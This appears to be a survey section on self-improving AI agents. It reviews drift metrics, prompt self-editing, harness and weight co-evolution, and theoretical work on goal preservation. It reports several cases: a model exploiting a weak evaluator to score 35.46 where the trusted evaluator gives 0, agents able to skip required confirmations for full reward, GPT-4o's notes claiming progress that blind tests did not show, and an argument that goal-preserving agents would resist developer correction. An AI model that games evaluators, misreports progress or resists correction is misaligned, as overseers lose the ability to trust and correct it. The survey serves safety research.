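The amount of outside information a system trains on can shrink over time without leaving a permanent gap between the system and the outside source. In a simple model, a share α of each round's training comes from the source and the rest from the system itself, and each round multiplies the gap by 1 − α. With a constant share of 5%, about 36% of the original gap remains after 20 rounds. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% remains after 99 rounds, even though the shares approach zero. But if the shares are 1/4,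 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. The gap approaches zero exactly when the shares add up to infinity. Zenil and colleagues make this point to correct the stronger claim that outside data must always stay above some fixed fraction.

Zenil and colleagues describe their thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. They measured whether language models predict like Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. They tested 26 model checkpoints on strings of digits generated by simple programs. A predictor that gives 10% of its weight to a basic counting rule can never trail that rule by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best model trailed by 4.5 bits and the median by 36.5. The tests did not track any model through generations of self-training.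 Zenil and colleagues also consider newer systems that build explicit models, including Fable and Astra, better candidates for stronger forms of induction and for model synthesis, though still limited.

Outside feedback on one ability may carry no information about another. The coding agent can check its patches by running them, so it isn't closed with respect to coding. But a test suite can't show whether the agent should have refused the request. The trilemma defines isolation only with respect to human safety standards, so an agent with a compiler, a test suite and no safety feedback still counts as isolated. Such an agent could improve at coding for a long time without any outside correction to how it handles dangerous requests.

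### The Goal Drift Index

A developer who wants to correct drift first has to detect it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index (GDI) that compares a model's current response with its first one. It is a weighted sum of four differences, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

The semantic part compares the meanings of the two responses. It represents each response as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The distributional part measures how far a collection of recent embeddings has moved from the original collection. The structural part compares features such as length, number of lines and the presence of code blocks, and the lexical part compares how often each word appears. People labelled examples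 of substantial drift, and the researchers chose the weights that best detected those examples and set the alarm threshold at 0.44. A response with differences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, in the order of the formula, would have a GDI of about 0.35, which would not trigger the alarm.

The index measures change, whether good or bad. Replacing a broken program with a correct one of a different design could raise it considerably. Deleting the word "not" from a permission check would hardly change it, even though the deletion could give every user access to private files. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad starting point.

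Two other checks cover some of what the index misses. One calculates the share of explicit constraints that a response satisfies, such as valid code syntax or no invented facts. When a response breaks a constraint, the model is instructed to fix it in the next prompt. This check stops the process automatically only when the share falls to zero, so a response could break four of five constraints without triggering a stop.

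The other check estimates the risk of regression, the chance that the next score will fall well below the best so far. It extends the recent trend and assumes scores follow a bell curve around it. For example, if the best score is 0.80 and a drop of 0.05 counts as a regression, the check estimates the chance that the next score will fall to 0.75 or lower. When the trend predicts 0.78 and scores typically vary by 0.04, that chance is about 23%.

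Sahoo and colleagues applied these checks to Qwen3-8B on 189 problems, with up to 20 cycles of improvement on each.

| Task | First score | Final score | Relative gain | Average GDI | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved the least, with a slight rise in its average score, and accounted for every violation. In 91 cases the model made something up, and in 48 it was overconfident. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that making an answer more fluent can also make it more likely to contain made-up claims. The study ran each kind of problem separately, so it can't show whether practice at programming made the model less truthful, a trade-off that a system with several abilities might face.

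The model also probably didn't modify itself in a lasting way. In each cycle, the model answers a problem, the framework evaluates the answer, and the model gets a new prompt to improve it. The paper calls the result an improved model, but it describes no retraining. The evaluation compares each answer with a reference solution, so the process isn't isolated from outside information either. The gains could come largely from giving the model several attempts with informed feedback.

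The researchers say the process would probably drift more without the safeguards, but they didn't test this either, so the low drift scores don't show that the safeguards worked. Some of the figures also conflict. In one place the paper reports that the process converged on 27.5% of problems, and in another, 91.5%. It calculates its regression rate from 3,780 cycles, the full 20 for each of the 189 problems, yet it reports that most problems converged after about eight.

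*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares which updates agents keep with and without safeguards. The safeguards cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. They made the agents more reluctant to change without making their judgements more accurate. Checks made when choosing an update agreed with later results on new tasks only about 56% of the time, with or without the safeguards.

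### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studied lasting changes that models made to their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation. Six models, whose weights stayed fixed, each started with an empty prompt. They could draft a new one, test it in conversations with a copy of themselves, and then adopt it, reject it or declare that no more changes were needed.

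Each model completed nine runs. In three it could do whatever it liked, in three it had to make itself happier, and in three it had to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. The 54 runs had a limit of 20 changes, except for one GPT-4o run that Stroganov let continue to its 101st prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always decided to stop, usually after a few changes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, decided to stop in only one of nine runs.

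The values in the prompts were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, if accuracy and transparency count as honesty. They usually appeared from the first prompt. No model wrote that it valued deception, power or harm. But the wording did change. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt had no words for at least one of the topics of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty that an earlier prompt had mentioned.

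The value words in a prompt are a poor guide to a model's behaviour. One of Claude Sonnet's runs ended with the prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This prompt doesn't mention safety, but the model's weights still contain its safety training, so the model may refuse dangerous requests as often as before. A model could also become less honest while keeping the word "honesty" in its prompt. Counting value words would not have measured the fall in refusals that Shao, Ren and colleagues found after an agent learned from ordinary programming.

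To test whether the changes improved the models' answers, Stroganov sampled changes from the runs in which models had to improve themselves. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions with the old prompt and again with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then compared the two answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. It saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

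| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o showed no detectable gain in any of the 20 comparisons, which covered changes from the start of its longest run to near the end, but its notes described steady progress. When it adopted its fiftieth prompt, it wrote of a "remarkable evolution", though the new prompt kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse. Most of Claude Opus's wins came from its first prompt, which replaced an empty one.

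Stroganov checked 631 notes in which the models explained or evaluated their changes and found no mention that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance. A gate that doesn't account for chance can accept changes indefinitely without improving anything.

The blind test doesn't rule out drift in GPT-4o. It compared each prompt only with the one just before it, and many small changes could add up even if the judge couldn't detect any of them alone. Even with 20 ties in 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence limit allows for a detectable difference in as many as 14% of changes. The test questions also came from the model itself. In GPT-4o's case, 78% were routine requests for help, and none involved a crisis or a request that could serve a harmful purpose, so the test could have missed a large change in how the model handled dangerous requests.

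### Isolating the effect of self-modification

Showing that safety has drifted requires, at minimum, running the same safety tests before and after the system changes. *SEABench* (2026) does this for updates meant to make an agent more capable, with no attacker involved. It gives each task a safety constraint and compares the agent's behaviour before any updates with its behaviour after a series of them.

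Researchers also need other copies of the same model to find out whether self-modification caused the change. Suppose an agent's refusal rate falls from 95% to 80% over 20 rounds of training on its own output. A second copy's rate falls to 84% after equally long training on programming problems written by people. A third copy gets no further training and scores 94% when retested. Of the 15-point fall, about one point would then reflect variation in the test, ten would come from further training of any kind, and only four from the agent's use of its own output. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* measured only the first of these copies, so its results can't be divided this way. *SAHOO* had no equivalent of the other two, and the prompt-editing study didn't measure refusal rates.

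When attacks often succeed after an agent has learned, much of that success rate may have been present beforehand. In one SkillMisevo-Bench experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues, attacks in fresh sessions succeeded 41.3% of the time after an agent had learned from nine malicious tasks. They succeeded 16.0% of the time before it had learned from any, so learning could explain only the increase of about 25 percentage points.

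Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that existing studies don't establish how common drift is when nobody is attacking the system. They propose letting an agent learn from ordinary successes, failures and corrections while the safety tests and the rules about what it may do stay fixed. If the agent can also revise the criteria for choosing its updates, the researchers should record each version, because a rising score may only mean that the criteria have become easier to meet. A change in the test results may also be an improvement, as when an agent starts refusing requests it should have refused all along.

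They would also record the examples that the agent discards. Suppose the coding agent handles 100 requests, completes 95 and correctly refuses five. If it keeps only completed tasks for training, the next round's data will include none of the refusals. This could weaken the agent's refusals even without an attacker or any bad examples, and the cause wouldn't appear in a list of accepted updates.

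## Agents that change their weights and surrounding code together

An agent that changes both its weights and its harness has more ways to improve than one that changes only one, but a change to either can make earlier checks of the other out of date. Suppose the coding agent often submits untested patches, so it adds a harness rule that forces it to run every test twice. The rule raises its score and the gate accepts it. The agent then retrains and learns to test its work without being forced to. The rule now only wastes time, but the results on record still show that it raises the score.

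*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) discusses harnesses, the code surrounding a model, that change while the model's weights stay fixed. Models differ in how they call tools, follow instructions and balance exploring against acting, so a harness tuned for one model often does worse with another. Retraining changes the model, so the old harness may no longer suit it. The parts of a harness also depend on each other, so a flaw in one quickly causes problems in the rest.

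The harness also affects how training changes the weights, because it shapes the attempts that the agent trains on. A common kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a task if the attempts all fail or all succeed. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that 16 attempts will all fail. If a new tool raises its success rate to 30%, that chance falls to 0.3%. A bad tool could instead fill the training data with bad habits, which would stay in the weights after someone removed the tool.

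Changing one part at a time can miss improvements that require changing both the weights and the code. A new tool doesn't help if the model never calls it, and the model can't practise calling a tool it doesn't have. But testing every combination takes a lot of computation, since ten versions of the weights and ten of the code make a hundred pairs. The capacity cap that Wang and colleagues propose would also have to cover all these combinations.

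### HASE and its two kinds of edit

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, describe a system called HASE, in which one model, Qwen3-8B, both solves tasks and edits its harness. It works in phases:

1. The model attempts tasks. It can rewrite certain harness files during an attempt, but those edits apply only to that attempt.
2. A local evaluator scores the solutions, and reinforcement learning makes the better attempts more likely. The model may repeat these two steps several times.
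3. At the end of the phase, a fixed program reviews the edits and makes the best one permanent.

HASE treats two kinds of edit differently. One kind, guidance edits, changes the prompts, memory or examples that the model sees. The model gets no reward for making a guidance edit, only for the solution it then produces. If that solution scores higher than one produced with the current harness would have, the edit becomes a candidate. At review, HASE keeps the candidate that does best on validation tasks.

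A model that can edit its evaluator could earn more reward by weakening it. At the end of each phase, HASE therefore compares the local evaluator with a trusted one that the model can't edit. Any solution on which the two evaluators disagree becomes a test case. The model earns reward for an evaluator edit only if the edit resolves such disagreements. HASE also checks that the edit doesn't break cases the evaluator already handled correctly.

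In one experiment the model had to pack circles into a square, and Luo and colleagues gave it a local evaluator that didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside. The model exploited this and got a local score of 35.46, while its score on the trusted evaluator was 0. The model then added the missing checks to the local evaluator, and both evaluators gave a score of 2.607. A later solution exploited a tolerance for overlap that was still too loose, which led to a second repair. The final score of 2.635983 matched the result of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. The two evaluators had agreed before the second flaw was found, so agreement on past cases doesn't show that an evaluator is correct. The method also needs a trusted evaluator, which is easy to write for circle packing but not for the long-term usefulness of software.

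HASE uses only one problem, also from geometry, to compare changing the harness alone with changing both the harness and the weights. The model had to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. With frozen weights, the score levelled off at 0.0219 after the evaluator was fixed. With training, it reached 0.0361 by phase 8, 65% higher. Luo and colleagues didn't test training the weights with a fixed harness.

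HASE did well on tasks kept out of training and selection, but these results don't separate the effect of changing the weights from that of changing the surrounding code. It identified diseases from descriptions of symptoms with 87.0% accuracy on 212 test cases, compared with 59.4% for Qwen3-8B with five examples in its prompt. An earlier system scored 86.8% with a model 15 times larger, a difference of less than one case. The review for this task tested candidate harnesses with the original weights instead of the weights being trained, so it didn't check the combination of harness and weights that the next phase would use.

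HASE also wrote formulas for predicting share prices and selected them using data up to 2020. In a simulation of 2021 to 2024, they earned an annual excess return of 14.35%, compared with a published figure of 7.89% for GPT-OSS-120B. During training, the model repeatedly rewrote the script that showed it earlier formulas, changing the selection from the last three to all of them, then the best ten, then the best three. Each edit changed which formulas the model was shown when it produced its next training data.

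### Evo² trains only the editor

*Evo²* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the difficulty by freezing the model that performs the tasks. It trains a second copy of that model, Qwen3.8-27B, to edit the harness.

Each cycle starts with a harness chosen from a tree of earlier versions. The editor changes the harness, and the frozen model attempts tasks with the new version. The editor then reads what happened and decides whether to keep that version, revise it, or add a strategy from another branch of the tree. The frozen model also tests any further changes. Working versions are added to the tree.

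The editor first learns to imitate its own successful edits and reviews. Reinforcement learning then rewards each decision according to how much it changed the task score. Each round of training covers either editing or reviewing, while a frozen copy of the editor does the other job, which keeps the training conditions steady within the round. The updated editor then runs the next cycles.

The model that performs the tasks never changes, so new weights can't invalidate an old test of a harness, but the model also never learns from the system's improvement. The system is still an example of recursive self-improvement because it gets better at improving harnesses.

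Xu and colleagues compared trained and untrained editors, using the same search procedure and starting harnesses.

| Held-out score (%) | Untrained editor | Trained editor |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (programming exercises) | 61.8 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| LoCoMo (memory of conversations) | 47.2 | 56.5 |
| LongMemEval (memory of conversations) | 57.1 | 67.7 |

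The gain on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance (*p* = 0.086). LongMemEval is the strictest test, because the researchers evolved the harness on LoCoMo and didn't use LongMemEval to select it. With further search, the full system reached 82.1% on Polyglot, while the best of four earlier methods reached 62.6%. Those methods used untrained editors. With an untrained editor, Evo² did no better than they did, so training explains most of its lead on Polyglot.

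The harnesses were partly specialised. The one that evolved on Polyglot solved 21% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.3% for the one that evolved there. The four earlier methods had the same problem, scoring between 16% and 20%. Xu and colleagues don't report the original harness's score on SWE-bench Verified, so the agent may have become worse at fixing bugs or may not have improved.

### Co-evolution without a stronger teacher

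Many systems that change both parts rely on a stronger model to write the harness edits. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, wanted to know whether a small model could manage without one. Their agent, Gemma 4 12B, handles customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Each round has five steps:

1. The current agent attempts 300 new tasks for each business, four times each.
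2. The original Gemma model studies the failures and writes rules for the harness. Automatic checks, a search for counterexamples and a retest remove many of the bad ones.
3. A gate compares the old and new harnesses on 200 validation tasks, with eight attempts at each.
4. The agent repeats the 300 tasks with the accepted harness, and reinforcement learning then trains its weights on further attempts at them.
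5. Another gate compares the new weights with the old ones, both using the new harness.

This order deals with both problems described at the start of this section, because the training data come from the current harness and the last gate tests the weights and harness that the agent will use together. Better rules also made more tasks useful for training. In the airline's first round, they reduced the number of tasks that the agent never solved from 71 to 42.

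After two rounds, the researchers tested all four combinations of old and new parts on official benchmark tasks that they had not used for training or selection.

| Success rate (%) | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules and weights | 72.6 | 56.0 |
| New rules only | 77.4 | 68.5 |
| New weights only | 78.3 | 62.5 |
| New rules and weights | 85.1 | 75.5 |

Using the new rules and new weights together beat using either alone by 6.8 to 13.0 points, and all four differences are statistically significant. This is the clearest evidence that gains from changing the weights and the harness can add together. But the joint process produced both the new rules and the new weights, so the table doesn't show what two rounds spent only on rules, or only on weights, would have achieved.

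The final agent's airline score rose by 19.5 points, but 11.5 of those points only made up for an earlier drop, which occurred when the researchers split the airline's policy into documents that the agent opens when it needs them. Compared with an agent that has the whole policy in its prompt, the final agent gained 8.0 points. The practice tasks covered the same topics as the official ones in similar proportions, so the results show success on new cases of familiar kinds.

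Rules and weights helped in different ways. On airline tasks that the original agent had failed in all four attempts, new rules alone gave a success rate of 27% and new weights alone 5%. On tasks it had always solved, new weights alone gave 99% and new rules alone 93%. Training made the agent more reliable but didn't teach it the facts in the rules. Without the new rules, the trained agent failed all 28 conversations about baggage in which it hadn't opened the booking document, just as the original agent had. Removing a rule can therefore still make an agent fail, even if it was trained with that rule.

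The gates are fairly lenient. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a harness change with no effect has a 75% chance of acceptance, counting the second attempt the system gets if the first fails. A change that lowers the score by 1.5 points has a 19% chance. This matters little over two rounds, but harmful changes could add up over hundreds.

### Failures that harness changes leave behind

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, changed the harness of trip-planning agents first and the weights afterwards. The agents used versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. A stronger model, Kimi K3, proposed harness edits for 13 rounds with the smaller model and five with the larger. The agents then trained on their own best attempts with the new harness.

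| Score on 72 held-out tasks | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness and weights | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| New harness only | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| New weights only | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| New harness and weights | 0.379 | 0.449 |

For the smaller model, the gains from changing the weights and changing the surrounding code added up. The larger model gained as much from either change alone as from both together. As a control, the larger model was trained on the same data with the answers shuffled, and its score fell by 0.227. The gains therefore came from the content of the attempts, not from training itself.

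Tian and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Harness changes mainly removed process failures, such as repeating the same call or running out of steps. On the development tasks, these fell from 64% to 37% of attempts for the smaller model and from 39% to 17% for the larger. The changes did not reduce the share of attempts that ended in a complete but poor plan, which rose from 10% to 28% for the smaller model. This does not necessarily mean the smaller model got worse at planning, because each failed attempt gets only one label. An attempt that would previously have got stuck in a loop may now count as a poor plan.

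For the larger model, weight training reduced poor plans from 28% to 5% of held-out attempts. The paper concludes that developers should use harness changes for process failures and weight training for poor content. The smaller model fits this rule less well, because training mostly helped it avoid loops and finish its plans, as the harness had.

The ceiling may be a limit of this particular procedure. The reports given to Kimi K3 emphasised details such as blocked calls and never summarised which planning requirements the agent had failed. But adding that summary for another agent, based on Gemma 4 12B, still produced a gain within the noise. Frozen weights were another obstacle. The gate rejected every tool proposed for the larger Qwen model because the agent never called any of them. Training might have taught the agent to use them, but training began only after the harness had stopped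 changing.

The same method raised the larger model's score on WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks, from 0.256 to 0.344 on 117 unseen tasks. Most of the gain during development came from showing the agent the last two web pages instead of one. Training the weights on the resulting attempts added no further gain. Tian and colleagues infer that training can build a change in the agent's behavior into the weights, but not information that the harness has to supply each time. The baggage rules in the customer-service study fit this explanation.

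### When the reachable set stays fixed

A ceiling on improvement can also follow from a simple argument about adding up gains, which Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, apply to coding agents. Suppose quality is a score between 0 and 1, an agent starts at *V*₀, and round *t* raises its expected score by η_*t*. The gains can't add up to more than the room that is left:

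η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − *V*₀.

An agent that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6 in total, so it can gain 0.05 or more in at most 12 rounds. If the rounds continue forever, the gains must approach zero, although a large gain can still follow several small ones.

If the set of solutions the agent can reach stays fixed, and none of them scores above *B*, the same argument applies with *B* in place of 1. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this the stationary case. If the set grows, *B* may rise and improvement can continue for longer, but only if some new solutions are better than the old ones. Gains that never fall below some fixed amount would also need a score with no maximum, so they couldn't continue indefinitely on a benchmark measured in percentages. The argument depends on an upper limit on scores, which a fixed set doesn't guarantee. If scores can be any whole number, a fixed set might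 contain a solution for every score.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply this to frozen weights by assuming that rewriting the harness can add to what an agent can reach, but that each set of weights has a ceiling no harness the agent builds can exceed. An agent with frozen weights must then level off eventually, though it may improve quickly before that. They conclude that safety assessments should track changes to the harness as well as retraining. An agent that also changes its weights can raise its ceiling, so the result gives no limit for it below the top of the scale.

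Even with frozen weights, the ceiling on an agent's capabilities might be very high. An agent that can write and run any code could train another neural network and use it as a tool, so the ceiling would include everything the second network could do.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested two Claude models on 55 software bugs, with four attempts at each. The average gain from each further attempt fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for the weaker one. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, as they acknowledge. The bugs still unsolved at later attempts were harder, and human programmers working before AI tools also changed less code as a session went on. The agents also revised patches, not their own weights or harness.

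They propose, but haven't run, an experiment that keeps the model fixed and gives it more and more capable harnesses. The customer-service study comes close to one step of that experiment. On airline tasks that the original agent had failed twice, it succeeded in at most 8% of its other attempts, compared with at least 25% when it had the new rules and the same weights. This supports the assumption that a harness can bring new solutions within practical reach.

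### Different runs and different task orders

Most of these experiments run the improvement process only once for each model and task. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a single run can be misleading, even when the weights never change. They re-tested two methods in which an agent writes notes after each task and uses them in later ones. Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures that worked, while ReasoningBank saves lessons from successes and failures. They ran each experiment three times, using GPT-5-mini agents on three sets of web-browsing tasks.

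Taking notes usually made results less consistent. The standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving maps, the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.8 percentage points without notes and 8.3 with ReasoningBank. Early luck affects which notes an agent writes, and those notes affect what it does later.

The order of the tasks mattered even more. WebArena is a set of 812 tasks, and in its usual order the early ones are easier. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse than with no notes. Across both methods and two benchmarks, performance fell significantly in six of eight tests with shuffled tasks.

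The agents knew whether each attempt had actually succeeded, so a faulty judge can't explain the losses. Some of the notes gave advice that was wrong for the setting, such as sending commands directly to a website's programming interface when the agent could only use a browser. Clearer instructions and more feedback during note-writing recovered 31% of the loss, and the rest remains unexplained.

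Gates can be just as sensitive to luck. In an earlier run that Tian and colleagues mention but don't report in full, one lucky evaluation set the standard too high, and the gate rejected eight changes in a row. They now retest a harness after accepting it, before comparing it with anything else. If an agent trains on its own attempts, mistakes caused by bad notes might also enter its weights, and deleting the notes would no longer remove those mistakes.

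### Rounds covered and skills lost

Each study changes the weights and the harness at different times. HASE trains the weights throughout a phase and updates the permanent harness at the end, the customer-service agent alternates between them, and the travel agents finished one before starting the other. The customer-service study covers two joint rounds. HASE's geometry results run to about phase 8. The HASE paper reports three phases for the share-price experiment but prints prompts from it labelled up to phase 8. The Evo² paper gives no number of rounds. Experiments this short would probably miss slow oscillations, or losses that take dozens of rounds to build up.

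The customer-service study has the most detailed record of separate skills. With the new rules alone, the agent got worse at several of them. Its success rate fell from 68% to 57% with emotional customers and from 76% to 68% at computing totals. These drops are only five and seven conversations respectively, so some of the decline may be chance. With both new rules and new weights, every skill in the published breakdown was above its starting level. On tasks that the original agent had solved in all four attempts, the final agent succeeded about 95% of the time. This fall comes from selecting tasks on which the original agent had been lucky. When Zhang and colleagues used two attempts to select the tasks that the original agent had solved and measured success on the other two, the final agent did slightly better than the original on those tasks.

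Some losses in the other studies seem more likely to be real. As the larger travel agent's average score rose, the share of its attempts that failed because of unsupported claims or unresolved items rose from 5% to 18%. Tian and colleagues link this to the file of lessons that Kimi K3 had added to the agent's harness. On WebArena-Lite, training the weights made the agent answer more often, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 44% to 39% or 37%, depending on the training method. HASE worked on one kind of task at a time, so its results can't show whether learning one skill damaged another.

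None of these experiments tested whether the agents became more willing to help with dangerous requests. The customer-service study did check for a related problem. Its reward depends on the final database and on what the agent tells the customer, so an agent can skip a required confirmation and still get full marks, and a rule that encouraged this could even raise the score. The counterexample search looks for such rules, but the original Gemma model both writes the rules and runs the search, so the search may miss problems that the model also missed when writing the rules.

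## Whether alignment should be held fixed

A developer worried about alignment drift might let the coding agent change anything about itself except its alignment. That rule could protect the agent's goals, such as writing software that serves its users, or its behaviour, such as waiting for a review before it publishes a package. It could also protect the evaluator, meaning the tests and criteria used to judge which updates count as improvements, or people's right to change the goals, behaviour or evaluator.

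Fixing one aspect of alignment can undermine another. Suppose the agent becomes able to edit the software that reviewers use. If the developer has fixed only the agent's behaviour, the agent still waits for every review, but the reviews may no longer catch anything. If the developer has fixed the agent's goals, the agent has a reason to leave the software alone, since weak reviews would harm users. But it also has a reason to stop the developer from changing those goals later.

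### Why a rational agent would keep its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would choose to preserve its utility function. At each step, their agent chooses an action and can also rewrite its own policy or utility function. Let *u*₀ be the original utility function, *u*_*k* the one the agent has at step *k*, and *h*_*k* everything that has happened by then. A factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. A "hedonistic" agent maximises the expected value of

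Σ γ^*k* *u*_*k*(*h*_*k*),

so it scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. A "realistic" agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^*k* *u*₀(*h*_*k*),

so it scores the whole future with its present function, and it correctly predicts how a rewrite would change its later actions. An "ignorant" agent also uses *u*₀, but it predicts the future as though rewrites had no effect on what it does.

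Suppose the coding agent scores one point for each bug it fixes and expects to fix 70. It could replace its utility function with one that always returns 100, but it would then have no reason to fix anything.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 70 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 70 | 70 |
| Realistic | 70 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, and the ignorant one might make it by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that optimises perfectly never makes a change that leads to worse results by its original utility function, *u*₀. This is because choosing the next policy is one of the agent's actions. If a new policy did worse by *u*₀ in some situation that might arise, keeping the old policy would have scored higher, so an optimal agent would have kept it.

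The proof assumes that the world doesn't respond to the rewrite itself. If a company offered to fix a thousand bugs on condition that the agent adopted new goals, accepting would be the best choice according to its old goals.

Perfect optimisation is a more serious assumption. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021) showed that an agent that sometimes chooses slightly worse actions can become exponentially more misaligned over time. Suppose an agent discounts the future by 10% a round and sometimes chooses actions up to one point worse than the best one. It might then accept a rewrite of itself that loses it eight points 20 rounds later, because discounting shrinks that loss to slightly less than one point today. Slightly wrong goals or a slightly wrong picture of the world didn't cause growing misalignment in their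 model. No trained neural network optimises perfectly, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem is a poor reason to expect one to keep its goals without help.

Where the theorem does apply, the agent preserves bad goals as well as good ones. It also has a reason to resist correction, because the same calculation assigns a value of 0 to a rewrite by the agent and to one by its developers. Developers who want stable goals and a lasting right to change them therefore have to include deference to people in those goals.

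### Trusting a successor one can't simulate

An agent that wants to preserve its goals also has to judge whether a smarter successor will share them. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call this problem "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge. If an agent could predict every move of its successor, it could make those moves itself, and the successor wouldn't be any smarter. The agent therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds, without knowing what it will do.

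*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed why this is difficult for an agent that relies on proofs, as a Gödel machine does. Suppose an agent acts only when a formal system *T* proves that the action serves its goals, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever *T* proves about the successor's actions is true.

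Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out the general form of this claim. If *T* could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent. No consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can do that. By Löb's theorem (1955), a stronger result, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true" only when it already proves *X*. The agent could therefore approve an action of its successor only if it could already prove that the action was safe, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

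The agent can instead use a stronger system than its successor does. An agent using *T*₁₀₀ might be able to trust a successor using *T*₉₉, which could trust one using *T*₉₈, and so on. But each generation can prove less than the last, and the sequence ends after 100 generations.

Trusting a successor too easily causes a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares discuss as the procrastination paradox. An agent must ensure that someone presses a button at some point. It proves that its successor will ensure this, so it doesn't press the button itself. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses it.

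The obstacle doesn't apply in every case. The proof behind a verified compiler covers one particular kind of change, so it doesn't require a general guarantee that every proof is sound. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities instead of requiring proofs and comes to trust its own future beliefs, though running it would take an impractical amount of computing power. Most present-day systems rely on tests, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. But the difficulty that Fallenstein and Soares describe remains, because a successor is most useful where it finds solutions that its predecessor didn't anticipate and the predecessor's tests don't cover.

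### An AI that might avoid improving itself

If successors are hard to trust, a capable AI might not want one. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would have the usual human reasons to fear building a more capable AI, since the successor might have different goals and be better at achieving them. "Want" and "fear" can be metaphors, because the argument only requires the AI to act as if it wanted and feared things.

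Unlike people, an AI could copy its objective function, the formula that rewarded it in training, into its successor. But this may not pass on its goals because, as Salib points out, the goals an AI learns can differ from that formula. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI only for opening chests with keys, and always gave it more chests than keys during training. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys anyway. It had apparently learned to value keys for themselves. Learned goals like this are spread across billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret, so the AI couldn't reliably copy them into a differently trained system. Even copying its goals exactly wouldn't always help the AI. If its goal is to bend as much metal as it can itself, a successor with the same goal would compete with it for metal.

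Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor with itself. Salib considers all six orders and thinks it most likely that recognising the danger comes first and alignment last. Recognising the danger would come early because an AI that understands what improvement means already understands most of what makes a successor dangerous. Alignment would come late because aligned systems seem to be a rare subset of capable ones. On this view, AIs of roughly human ability would stop and try to solve alignment first, which would give people time to solve it too. If alignment were easier than improving AI, AIs might improve without a pause, but people would probably also solve alignment soon.

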